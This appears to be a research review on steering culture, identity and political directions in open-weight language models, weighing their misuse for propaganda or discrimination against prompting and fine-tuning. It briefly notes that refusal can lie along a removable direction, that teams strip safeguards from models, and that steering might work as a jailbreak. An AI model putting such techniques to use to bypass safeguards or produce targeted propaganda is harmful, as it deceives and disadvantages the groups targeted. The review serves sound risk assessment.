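# Misuse potential of steerable identity and culture directions in open-weight models

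## What a direction inside a language model is, and what misuse would require

Identity and culture directions are patterns in the internal calculations of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each corresponds to something like a nationality, a political leaning or a social group. Someone with a copy of the model can strengthen or weaken such a pattern while the model runs, which shifts the text it produces, for instance toward Turkish names and dishes or toward conservative positions on tax.

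Much of this work is meant to help models better serve people outside America and Britain, since models tend to answer as if everyone lived there. But a propagandist could use the same technique, as could an employer who wants a screening tool that quietly prefers one nationality. It is less clear whether the technique would help them, since anyone can also change a model's output by typing an instruction or training the model a little further.

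### Open weights

A language model consists mainly of its weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as parameters expressing how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to one another. Training sets these numbers. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, which makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter it. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these releases leave out the training data and code.

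A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall copies of weights already released. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list this among five properties that distinguish open models. The other four are broader access, greater customizability, the ability to run the model on one's own machine, and the developer's inability to monitor its use. Customizability matters most here because anyone with the weights can also read and change every intermediate number the model computes.

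Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers by skill and resources into ordinary users, who run published tools unmodified; skilled developers with a single powerful machine; professional teams; and organizations with resources like those of a model developer. They add that these groups help each other. For example, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which an ordinary user then only has to download.

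### Layers, activations and directions

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen of them in a small model. Each layer looks at the lists for the current token and the earlier ones, computes a correction, and adds it to what was already there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, write this step as a sum. With h for a token's list and g for the layer's correction, it comes to:

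h after the layer = h before the layer + g

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list of numbers into a probability for every possible next token. The list at any given layer is called the activation. A list of two numbers would mark a point on a sheet of paper. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the list has 12,288 numbers and marks a point in a space with 12,288 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which one concept varies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares processing an input to setting thousands of sliders, one for each direction.

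The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to older networks for processing words, in which the step from "queen" to "king" was roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". Researchers now call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. A related idea, superposition, explains how a model could represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

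The hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of both. Sentiment, truthfulness and a liberal–conservative political perspective are represented as directions, while days of the week form a circle. In two models, the relation between a country and its capital is linear but the relation between a company and its chief executive is not, apparently because the training text mentions countries and their capitals together far more often. If that explanation carries over to cultures, groups that seldom appear in training text may have poorer directions, or none worth using. Theory predicts linear structure in the last layer, but experiments keep finding the best directions in the middle layers, including the one for political perspective, and nobody has explained why.

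Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a concept being readable from the activations and the model using it to produce its answer. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested readability in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* by removing country names from statements about 22 countries and training a simple linear classifier to guess the country from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model. The classifier scored 53.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, where chance would give 4.5, so the activations do contain information about the country. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes too.

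### Computing a direction and steering with it

The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts, one with the concept (D⁺) and one without it (D⁻). The researcher runs both sets through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the last token, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) over D⁺ − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x) over D⁻

The result v is the steering vector. Steering then means adding it, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation while the model works on a new input:

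h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes toward the concept and a negative one pushes away from it. The weights stay as they were.

Veselovsky and colleagues built some of their culture pairs by asking the same question with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" before it. The example below uses invented values to show how this would work in an imaginary model whose activations have only two numbers.

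| Question | With "I live in Turkey" | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common first name | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| A usual breakfast | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| A large city nearby | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is (3, 1). Someone asks the model what a neighbor is probably called, without mentioning Turkey or any other country, and the activation is (1, 3). Suppose that the later layers choose between "Mehmet" and "George" using only the first number, h₁, and that the probability of "Mehmet" is 1/(1 + e^−(h₁ − 2)). Without steering, h₁ is 1 and the probability of "Mehmet" is 27%. With α = 1, the activation becomes (4, 4) and the probability rises to 88%. It is 62% with α = 0.5 and about 2% with α = −1.

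The second number also moved, from 3 to 4. Suppose it tracks how formal the text is. The Turkish prompts in the table happened to be a little more formal than the neutral ones, so the vector carries some formality along with the culture. Directions in real models have the same problem. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) pushed three small open models along one axis of cultural values, and the models also shifted along another.

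The three differences in the table do not quite point the same way, which can make steering less reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines why steering works for some behaviors and hardly at all for others. Across 36 sets of questions put to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, steering was more reliable where the individual differences pointed the same way. Even a vector that works on average can have no effect on a particular input, or the opposite of the intended one. High steering strengths also degrade the writing in real models. In the toy example, α = 10 would move the activation to (31, 13), far from anything that ordinary text produces. Khanuja and colleagues tried a range of strengths and discarded those that consistently gave poor prose.

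### Sparse autoencoders

Averaging and subtracting requires somebody to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small second network, starts from the activations instead. Its encoder expands each activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and its decoder approximates the original activation as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature. Training penalizes both approximation errors and active features, so almost all features are zero for any one token. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. They found features for countries, cities and the Golden Gate Bridge, and could steer the model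 by turning features up.

The method suits culture because one country can have many features, such as ones for its food, institutions and place names. Khanuja and colleagues selected the features that carried the most information about country and combined them into a single steering vector, which they added using the same formula, h′ = h + αv. They did not have to train an autoencoder because ones for Gemma and Llama were free to download, and a misuser would not have to train one either. In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), deleting such features worsened performance on cultural tasks, which is some evidence that models use them. Still, a feature's name is a human guess. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes reliable feature recovery as an open challenge and cautions that a readable feature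 may not explain what the model computes.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Steering is an alternative to two older ways of changing what a model writes. The first is prompting, which means putting instructions or context, such as "I live in Turkey", into the input. Prompting needs hardly any skill and no access to the weights, so it also works on closed models, although a model may refuse the request.

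Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples, which changes its weights. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, so each new version of a 175-billion-parameter model takes up as much storage as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap variant. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weight matrix W and train only a correction, which they write as the product of two thin matrices:

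h = Wx + BAx

If W has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, it holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, and together they hold 98,304 numbers. For GPT-3, this cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In Hu and colleagues' tests, quality was as good as with full fine-tuning or better.

A steering vector is smaller again, at 12,288 numbers for one layer of such a model. Braun notes that steering usually needs less data than conventional fine-tuning and takes little compute to apply. This advantage is not decisive for a misuser with few resources, because LoRA had already reduced the resources needed for fine-tuning, and prompting needs fewer than either. Steering also requires access to the activations. Providers of closed models sometimes sell fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 in early 2024, but they keep the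 activations on their servers. In practice, therefore, outsiders can steer only open-weight models.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. People wrote propaganda before open models existed, so a model's ability to write it does not by itself show that the model has made propaganda worse. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk in open models. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes how much of the harm would happen without open models, lists existing defenses, gathers evidence that open models add harm, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

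Kapoor and colleagues' comments on disinformation apply directly to steering, which changes only the writing. They examined a study showing that language models make propaganda text cheaper to produce, and replied that it had not shown whether anyone wanted more such text or whether the text worked on readers. They also thought that distribution, which includes keeping up fake accounts and dodging moderation, probably costs more than the writing.

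Under the same framework, however, the paper rates the marginal risk from open models as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned models with people who have no expertise.

Developers have since started making this comparison. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports a pre-release assessment of how much harm OpenAI's gpt-oss models might add beyond models already available, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. But Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison of this kind, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. The approach also has a weakness. Tse and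 colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable on its own.

The right way to judge the misuse risk of directions is to compare steering a model with prompting or fine-tuning it, which anyone with the weights can already do. This comparison is narrower than one between open and closed models. Harm done with a steered model counts against steering only to the extent that prompting or fine-tuning the same model would have done less harm.

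### Four claims inside the misuse claim

The worry that people will use identity and culture directions for propaganda or discrimination combines four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Adding the direction moves the output toward the intended group. The text has to become more Turkish, or more conservative, without turning into caricature or falling apart. Experiments that steer models toward a country's culture or a political position test this, and so do experiments with race, gender and nationality directions in hiring, where the output is a decision about a candidate.

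2. Steering does this more cheaply or better than prompting or fine-tuning. Only side-by-side comparisons can settle the point. Models without refusals matter here too, because a model that no longer declines requests may do what a propagandist wants on a plain written instruction. The record of real influence operations adds evidence of another sort, namely which tools operators chose when nobody was running an experiment.

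3. The output changes what people believe or how others treat them. For propaganda, this depends on whether a message fitted to a group persuades its members more than a good general message does, which researchers have tested on human readers. Discrimination can skip persuasion altogether. If a company lets a model rank applicants, a shift in the ranking is already a shift in how it treats them.

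4. No defense stops it. Refusal is the safeguard closest to hand, and in many open models it too appears to lie along a direction that a user can remove. Filtering the training data, labeling machine-written text and moderating social media are separate defenses. A person running an open model at home can strip out labels, as Tse and colleagues note, but still has to get the text past the platforms where people would read it.

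## Steering models toward a country's culture

Steering a model toward Turkish culture can mean several things. The model may give more answers that are true of Turkey, such as which first names are common there. It may express values that are widespread in Turkey, for instance on religion or authority. Or it may write text that a Turkish reader would take for a Turk's. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, it can list Turkish dishes correctly and still sound foreign. Someone running a fake local account mostly needs the last of these, which is also the hardest to test.

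Experiments show fairly clearly that steering brings out local facts, but its effect on values is less precise. The main studies relied only on other language models to judge whether steered text reads as native.

### Asking in a language and naming a country

If someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answers orange. If the question is what color a pumpkin is in Japan, it answers green, which is what most pumpkins there are. Veselovsky and colleagues call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. In the implicit case, only the language of the question hints at the culture. In the explicit case, the prompt also includes a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The gap is then:

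gap = share of local answers with the country named − share of local answers with only the language as a clue

To measure this, the researchers built a benchmark of about 12,000 items in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with each language standing for one country (Bangladesh in the case of Bengali). Each question has two options, and the wrong one is usually American. In one part, the model being tested chooses which of two names is more likely to be the user's, such as Sergey or Bill. In another, it chooses where the user probably lives, such as Chicago or Istanbul. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote a third part about food, drink, traditions and laws, which includes a choice between rakı and whiskey as the most common alcoholic drink "around here". The rest comes from CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about customs, with the country names removed. The researchers asked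 every question with the options in both orders because models tend to favor an option based on its position.

All seven models tested had a gap. It averaged 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B. The gap was also smaller in the larger Llama model, at 20 points with 70 billion parameters compared with 37 points with 8 billion. The widest gap, 68 points, was in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model designed to be multilingual.

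Adding very little text to the prompt closes most of the gap. Putting a single Russian word, such as "borscht" or "ruble", before the question cut the gap for Gemma 2 9B in Russian from 39 points to 10. Stating only the user's language worked about as well as naming the country on most of the models, though not on the two small Llamas. The models therefore already have much of the local knowledge but don't use it unless the prompt contains a relevant cue. Steering is useful to a misuser only if it has some advantage over adding one word to the prompt.

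### Local facts

Before steering anything, Veselovsky and colleagues looked for where in Gemma 2 9B the cultural context takes effect. They ran a question with a cultural clue, copied the activation of its last token at one layer, and pasted it into a run of the same question without the clue. The version with the clue labeled its options with letters and the other used numbers, so the format of the answer helped show what the copied activation carried. Pasting at an early layer changed nothing, because later layers overwrote it. Pasting at a late layer made the model give a letter, so the activation already contained the finished answer from the other run. Between about layers 23 and 30 of the model's 42, the model answered with a number, as its own question required, but chose the local option. At that depth, the activation carries the culture without the answer, and the model must be using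 that information, since changing the activation changed the output.

They computed a steering vector for each country from pairs of prompts in which the added sentence had switched the model's choice to the local option. They added the vector at a single layer and tried strengths from −2 to 2. Steering worked from about layer 19 to layer 28, usually best at strength 2. Negative strengths made the answers more American.

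Steering with a vector computed from English prompts raised the share of local answers for Russia from 53% to 79%, compared with 88% when the prompt named the country. Veselovsky and colleagues had reported 55%, 78% and 86% in their 2025 preprint. They chose the best layer and strength separately for each country, which somewhat overstates the effect of steering if they used the same questions to choose these settings and to test them.

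Two-option questions have a larger weakness. When the wrong answer is nearly always American, a vector could score well just by steering the model away from American answers. The researchers therefore also wrote questions with five options, one from each country. The table compares results on the two formats for vectors computed from prompts in the local language. Random guessing would score 50% with two options and 20% with five.

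| Country | Two options, language only | Two options, steered | Two options, country named | Five options, language only | Five options, steered | Five options, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 63% | 79% | 89% | 42% | 72% | 86% |
| France | 55% | 65% | 88% | 23% | 31% | 86% |
| Russia | 53% | 76% | 88% | 29% | 54% | 91% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 92% | 29% | 53% | 84% |
| United States | 52% | 70% | 88% | 22% | 60% | 85% |

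With five options, steering still helped for every country, so the vectors point toward particular countries. But it fell further behind naming the country in all five cases, with the gap growing from 12 points to 37 for Russia and from 24 to 55 for France. The French vector did barely better than guessing, while results weakened least for Bangladesh.

The vectors also carried over between topics. A vector computed only from the questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 47% to 90%. On the questions about food, traditions and laws, it raised the share from 48% to 62%, while naming the country gave 84%. So a list of popular first names, which anyone can find online, is enough to compute a vector that also changes answers on other topics. But it has much less effect on answers about customs, where an outsider is more likely to make mistakes.

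Veselovsky and colleagues also tried a "universal" vector. For Russia, they averaged the other countries' vectors. If the result still made answers in Russian more Russian, the model would have something like a general setting for "answer as a local" and would infer the place from the prompt's language. On two-option questions, the universal vector reached 69% for Russia, better than no steering but worse than Russia's own vector. On five-option questions it reached 57%, slightly more than Russia's own. A vector that only steered the model away from the American answer would leave it guessing among four options, for a score of about 25%. The results for France (29%) and the United States (37%) were much weaker, and the researchers say they have not tested the idea rigorously.

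All these gains came on prompts that don't name a country, and steering can have almost no effect when the question already names one. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a yearly competition for language systems. The competition's multiple-choice questions name the place, such as one asking which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. The system steered Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than Gemma 2 9B, and came seventh of 17 teams with 86.96% correct, against 96.78% for the winner.

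That score is weak evidence about steering, because the unsteered model was already good. In later tests with six models, the best improvement for any single combination of language and region was 1.5 points. Average gains across regions stayed under half a point, and some regions got worse. As a check, the team added random vectors at the same layers, which had almost no effect. The real vectors moved scores further in both directions, so they did have an effect but did not reliably improve results.

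Al Ghussin and colleagues made their vectors from language instead of culture. For each language, they took the first 1,000 sentences from FLORES, a collection of translated sentences, and subtracted the average activation for all the other languages. Spanish-speaking countries such as Mexico and Ecuador therefore shared one vector. Veselovsky and colleagues had a similar problem when they subtracted the activations for English prompts from those for the translated prompts. That vector reached only 61% for Russia, against 79% for the one based on "I live in Russia". Steering toward a country apparently requires a vector built from examples about that country, and the vector should help most when the prompt doesn't mention the country.

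### Stories, stereotypes and local readers

A model that chooses rakı over whiskey may still be unable to write something that people in Turkey would read as their own. To test open-ended writing, Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 requests, such as a short story about a boy and his kite or a recipe for a local dish, and collected 30 answers to each. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers and compared the lists to score how alike the answers were, with a higher score meaning more repetition.

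Naming the country in the prompt made the texts more alike on all five models measured. With Gemma 2 9B in Russian, similarity was 0.265 without a country, 0.312 with one, and 0.283 with steering. The Bengali scores were 0.367, 0.400 and 0.359. Steered texts were about as varied as ordinary ones, and more varied than texts from a prompt that named the country. The differences are consistent across languages but amount to a few hundredths. Variety could matter to someone who needs hundreds of posts that do not look like copies of one another.

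GPT-4o also compared pairs of texts and judged which relied more on clichés about the culture. For American texts, the stereotype score was 0.40 with the country named and 0.16 with steering. Steered texts also scored lower for Turkish (0.10 against 0.22), Russian and Bengali, but higher for French (0.27 against 0.19). Steered texts tended to be less stereotyped overall, but only the American difference is clearly outside the margins of error, so the overall tendency doesn't reliably predict the result for any one country.

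GPT-4o's ratings of how faithful the texts were to the culture suggest that steering did not look better simply because it localized less. That was a possibility because a text with no local content can hardly contain local stereotypes, and the unsteered texts scored almost zero. Steering was rated more faithful than the unsteered model in every language. It also beat naming the country in every language except Turkish, though the lead was large only in Bengali (0.46 against 0.18). GPT-4o also rated the steered texts more fluent than the prompted ones in all five languages, which is the study's closest test of whether they sound native.

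Steering worked less well in sample texts from the same study, where the model sometimes described another country's culture. When asked in English to describe a traditional dance, the model steered toward Turkey chose the dabke, which it said comes from Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. For a local recipe, it gave muhammara, which it called Syrian. With the Bangladeshi vector, it described bharatanatyam, a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India, and with the Russian vector it gave a recipe for borscht labelled "Ukrainian". With the French vector, it chose the cancan and cassoulet, which are both French. These are only a handful of examples, and the prompts named no country. Still, a Turkish or Bangladeshi reader would notice the mistakes at once, and presenting Ukrainian borscht as the local dish would undermine an attempt to pass as Russian.

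Khanuja and colleagues found a plausible reason for such errors in the sparse-autoencoder features behind their own vectors, which they call Cultural Embeddings. Some features correspond to a region more than to a country. Turkey's strongest features included one for Middle Eastern cuisine and one for Islam, and the Islam feature was also among Egypt's strongest. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil. Steering toward Japan also made the output more similar to what the model associates with South Korea and China.

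The most distinctive features for Russia concerned sanctions and international relations, with little about food or daily life. Khanuja and colleagues attribute this to how the training text frames Russia. If they are right, a direction can capture how outsiders write about a country, which would make it harder to use for writing as an insider.

Their results are nevertheless the best for steering on open-ended writing. They computed vectors for 22 countries from about 4,300 short statements, half from an existing collection and half written by GPT-4.1, and used the same 24 writing requests. Two language models judged which of two texts was more faithful to the culture and which used rarer cultural details, and a disagreement between the judges counted as a tie. Gemma 2 9B, steered without any mention of the country, beat the same model prompted with "I am from" and the country's name in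 48% of comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%. On rarity it won 53% and lost 17%. Combining steering with the prompt worked better still, beating the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

The comparison's design gives steering some advantage, because the researchers tuned the steering strength for each country but used the same one-sentence prompt for all of them. They picked the smallest strength at which the steered texts scored higher than the prompted ones while staying fluent. A longer prompt might have removed this advantage.

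Results also varied a lot by country. On faithfulness, steering without a country name won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost 3. For Egypt it won 5 and lost 11, and for Israel it won 5 and lost 10. When the prompt also named the country, steering won more comparisons than it lost for both Egypt and Israel, with 13 wins and 5 losses for Egypt. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the vector alone fails to identify these countries and that the name anchors it, but they have no explanation for why this happens only for some countries.

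The model judges are a weak point. Asked to review an imaginary gadget in a prompt that named India, the model wrote about a tea maker for chai lovers. When the researchers also steered it toward India, it praised a divine brass flute from the house of Lord Krishna, and the judges' faithfulness score rose from 7 to 8 out of 10. In the kite story, adding steering to the Egyptian prompt replaced a boy called Youssef with one called Ka-Ra, whose kite bore hieroglyphs and the god Horus, and the score rose from 5 to 6. An Indian or Egyptian reader might well take either text for parody. A judge that learned about these countries from the same kind of text as the writing model may share its clichés, and asking for rare cultural details probably favors exotic ones.

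Neither Veselovsky and colleagues nor Khanuja and colleagues had people from these countries read the stories, though Veselovsky and colleagues recommend such a study. Models judged the stories instead, so the results show that steering adds cultural content, but not whether a local would believe the story or whether believing it would change anyone's opinion.

### Local values

Reproducing facts about Vietnamese cooking is different from answering questions about religion or obedience as most Vietnamese people would. Researchers can compare a model's answers to questions about values with those from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their values since 1981. Political scientists often summarize its results on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs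 from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and political participation.

Putting the survey's questions directly to a model works badly. Dang and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 10% of them when told to answer as a person from a given country, and 30% when the prompt included a detailed profile of that country. Qwen-3-4B gave 40% of its answers near the middle of the scale. They therefore turned ten of the survey's topics into 600 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to support an employer's plan to replace religious holidays with ones that employees choose themselves. The model has to pick A or B, and the researchers read the scores it assigns to the two letters instead of waiting for it to write an answer. If z₊ is the score of the secular or self-expression option and z₋ that of the other one, the probability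 of the former is:

P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, P is 73%. Averaging over many dilemmas places the model on the map, where the researchers can compare its position with a country's.

Each of the researchers' steering vectors contrasts dilemmas followed by the secular (or self-expression) choice with the same dilemmas followed by the opposite choice. The vectors contain no information about any country. To steer toward Vietnam, the researchers adjusted the strength until the model came as close as possible to the Vietnamese survey averages, and they did the same for India, Mexico and Denmark. They used half of the dilemmas to compute the vectors and the other half to test them.

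Steering shifted all three models tested, Llama the least, but increasing the strength beyond about 0.5 or 0.6 had no further effect. The models came closest to the human averages when the researchers combined steering with a prompt that described the country's survey answers in detail. The improvement from this combination was statistically significant for every pairing of model and country except Gemma with Denmark.

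Dang and colleagues also measure how far a push along one axis spills over onto the other:

E = shift along the other axis / shift along the intended axis

An E of 0 would mean perfect control. With steering alone, E averaged 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, so each step toward secular values came with roughly three-quarters of a step toward self-expression on average. Adding a prompt reduced E to 0.53 for Llama but barely helped with Gemma. The two kinds of values also go together among people, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries, and the models may have learned this from human writing. These vectors would be poorly suited to creating a character with traditional views on religion and liberal views on everything else.

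Dang and colleagues asked 65 Vietnamese respondents both the original survey questions and matching dilemmas. For six of the ten topics, people's answers to one significantly predicted their answers to the other, which supports using the dilemmas to measure values on those topics. The respondents did not judge the models, so the study does not show whether they would have recognized the steered model's choices as Vietnamese. The models also only chose between A and B, so the experiment shows a shift in stated preferences, but not whether the models could express those preferences convincingly in an essay or a comment.

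Steering did less well against other methods in a test on moral dilemmas. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, used questions derived from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The answers vary by country, for instance on whether to favor the young over the old. For each of 20 countries, the benchmark records the strength of six such preferences, and the misalignment score is the distance between the model's six numbers and the country's:

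misalignment = √(Σ (model's preference − country's preference)²)

Without modification, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 0.454, where lower is better. Giving it a paragraph describing the country's values changed the score only to 0.452. Activation steering lowered it to 0.430, an improvement of about 5%, and prompting the model to answer as six different people lowered it to 0.364. The paper's own method had the best score, 0.346. It has the model answer as four people from the country: a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person and the average citizen. It combines the four answers, then shifts each decision toward the average of its earlier decisions for that country.

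Dao-Sy and colleagues object to steering mainly because the countries worst served by current models rarely have access to a model's internals. Someone who downloads an open model to misuse it has that access, so the objection matters little in that case.

The misalignment score improves when a model is less extreme, whichever country it is imitating. When the researchers gave their method the profile of the most distant country instead of the right one, misalignment rose by at most 0.003 on a 7-billion-parameter model and by about 0.02 on a 14-billion-parameter one. Much of the method's improvement therefore had little to do with the particular country. The same may be true of the small gain from steering, so this test is only weak evidence that steering can express a country's values.

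### Side effects, cost and misuse warnings

Steering toward a culture makes models somewhat less accurate on other tasks. Veselovsky and colleagues found that it lowered Gemma 2 9B's scores by 2 to 4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The losses on TruthfulQA were largest on topics such as superstition and the paranormal and small on health and economics. Even the American vector lowered the scores, which suggests that some of the damage comes from disturbing the activations at all. Dang and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B's score on a multilingual version of MMLU fell from 60.8% to 53.0% under their heaviest combination of steering and prompting, though a detailed prompt alone lowered it to 56.2%. A propagandist may not mind if a model gets worse at subjects like chemistry, but errors about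 the target country would be more of a problem.

Steering a model toward a country's culture takes little computing power. An earlier version of the values study, *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026), needed about 18 hours on modest graphics processors accessed through Kaggle, an online data-science platform. Khanuja and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single high-end processor. A skilled individual could get access to either setup, and an organized group could do so easily.

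Khanuja and colleagues warn that adversaries could manipulate cultural features to produce misinformation or offensive text, and that steering too hard could produce caricatures. They tested only harmless writing requests, so the warning about misinformation is untested, but their samples lend some support to the warning about caricatures. Dang and Masud suggest, as an idea for future research, that steering might serve as a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's training, for models that resist other methods.

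Dang and colleagues call steering dual-use because the vector that moves a model toward a population's values can also move it away from them, or make a minority's views dominate the output. They release their vectors for research only and advise against deploying them without human oversight. Their experiments support the concern about moving a model away from a population's values, since negative steering strengths moved all three models along the same path in the opposite direction. They did not try to make a minority view dominate, and their vectors would be poorly suited to it because they describe two broad axes rather than any particular group.

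## Steering models' political views

Researchers can check a direction for American political views against an outside measure, but no comparable measure exists for how Turkish a text is. Political scientists use a method called DW-NOMINATE to score every member of Congress from their voting record. Members who usually vote together get similar scores, on a scale from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

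Steering a model along a liberal–conservative direction changes the slant of its short texts and questionnaire answers. But it tends to shift several kinds of opinion at once, and a direction computed from American data fits some countries' politics badly.

### Finding the direction

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a direction that represents political perspective in three small open-weight models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They worked with attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head has its own short activation.

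The researchers asked each model for a statement by each of 552 politicians, namely the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president. They recorded the activations just before the model began to write. For every head they then fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts a politician's score from the head's activation x:

predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

The weights θ also define a direction, since moving the activation along θ raises the predicted score fastest.

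The researchers fitted the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. With Llama 2's best attention head, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.854 with the real one. A perfect match would be 1, and probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did about equally well, which supports the idea that the models represent ideology as a direction. The probes also predicted the slant of 400 American news outlets, with a correlation of 0.798 for Llama 2, although the researchers had trained them only on politicians.

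Much of this signal comes from the politicians' names. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) asked models to spell each name backwards, a task with no political content, and the best head in Llama 2 still reached 0.771. The probes may detect what a model remembers about a person as well as a general idea of conservatism. Steering is a better test of the general idea because the steered text need not mention any politician.

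### Effects on short texts

Kim and colleagues steered with the usual formula at every token the model wrote. They used each head's probe weights θ as the vector and scaled the push by σ, the standard deviation of that head's activations:

x′ = x + ασθ

Positive values of α push the model toward conservative text. The researchers steered between 16 and 96 heads at once and collected 1,134 short statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change.

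GPT-4o rated the ideology of each statement's writer on a seven-point scale. As a check, three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans rated 21 of the statements, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. The trend is clear, but many statements depart from it, especially those from Mistral and Vicuna. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion. When α was above 30 or below −30, fewer than 40% of any model's texts were coherent.

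Even at moderate steering strengths, the text could be awkward enough that a propagandist would have to rewrite it. When steered to the right with α = 20, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

In another example, steering kept the model's position the same but changed its reasons to suit a different audience, which is closer to what a propagandist might want. The researchers gave Llama 2 a list of facts about the ADVANCE Act, an American law on nuclear power that the model had not encountered in training. The model supported the law when steered left because it would cut greenhouse gas emissions and help marginalized communities, and when steered right because America should not rely on Russia and China for energy. On a car workers' strike, however, the right-steered model produced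 only a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, computed a partisan direction from how politicians write instead of how they vote. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B. Given one random Republican tweet and one random Democratic tweet, a probe at layer 18 would rank them correctly 94.5% of the time. A direction computed with the usual method of subtracting averages would do so only 71.5% of the time.

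Tam then steered the model on 150 prompts, many of them unfinished sentences. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, and when steered right, it predicted a nightmare for taxpayers. Tam describes the shifts as systematic and predictable but reports examples instead of a success rate, and in some examples the steering didn't work as intended. When steered right on repealing Obamacare, the model listed medical charities that oppose repeal. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats, it attacked the idea when steered left and defended its legality when steered right.

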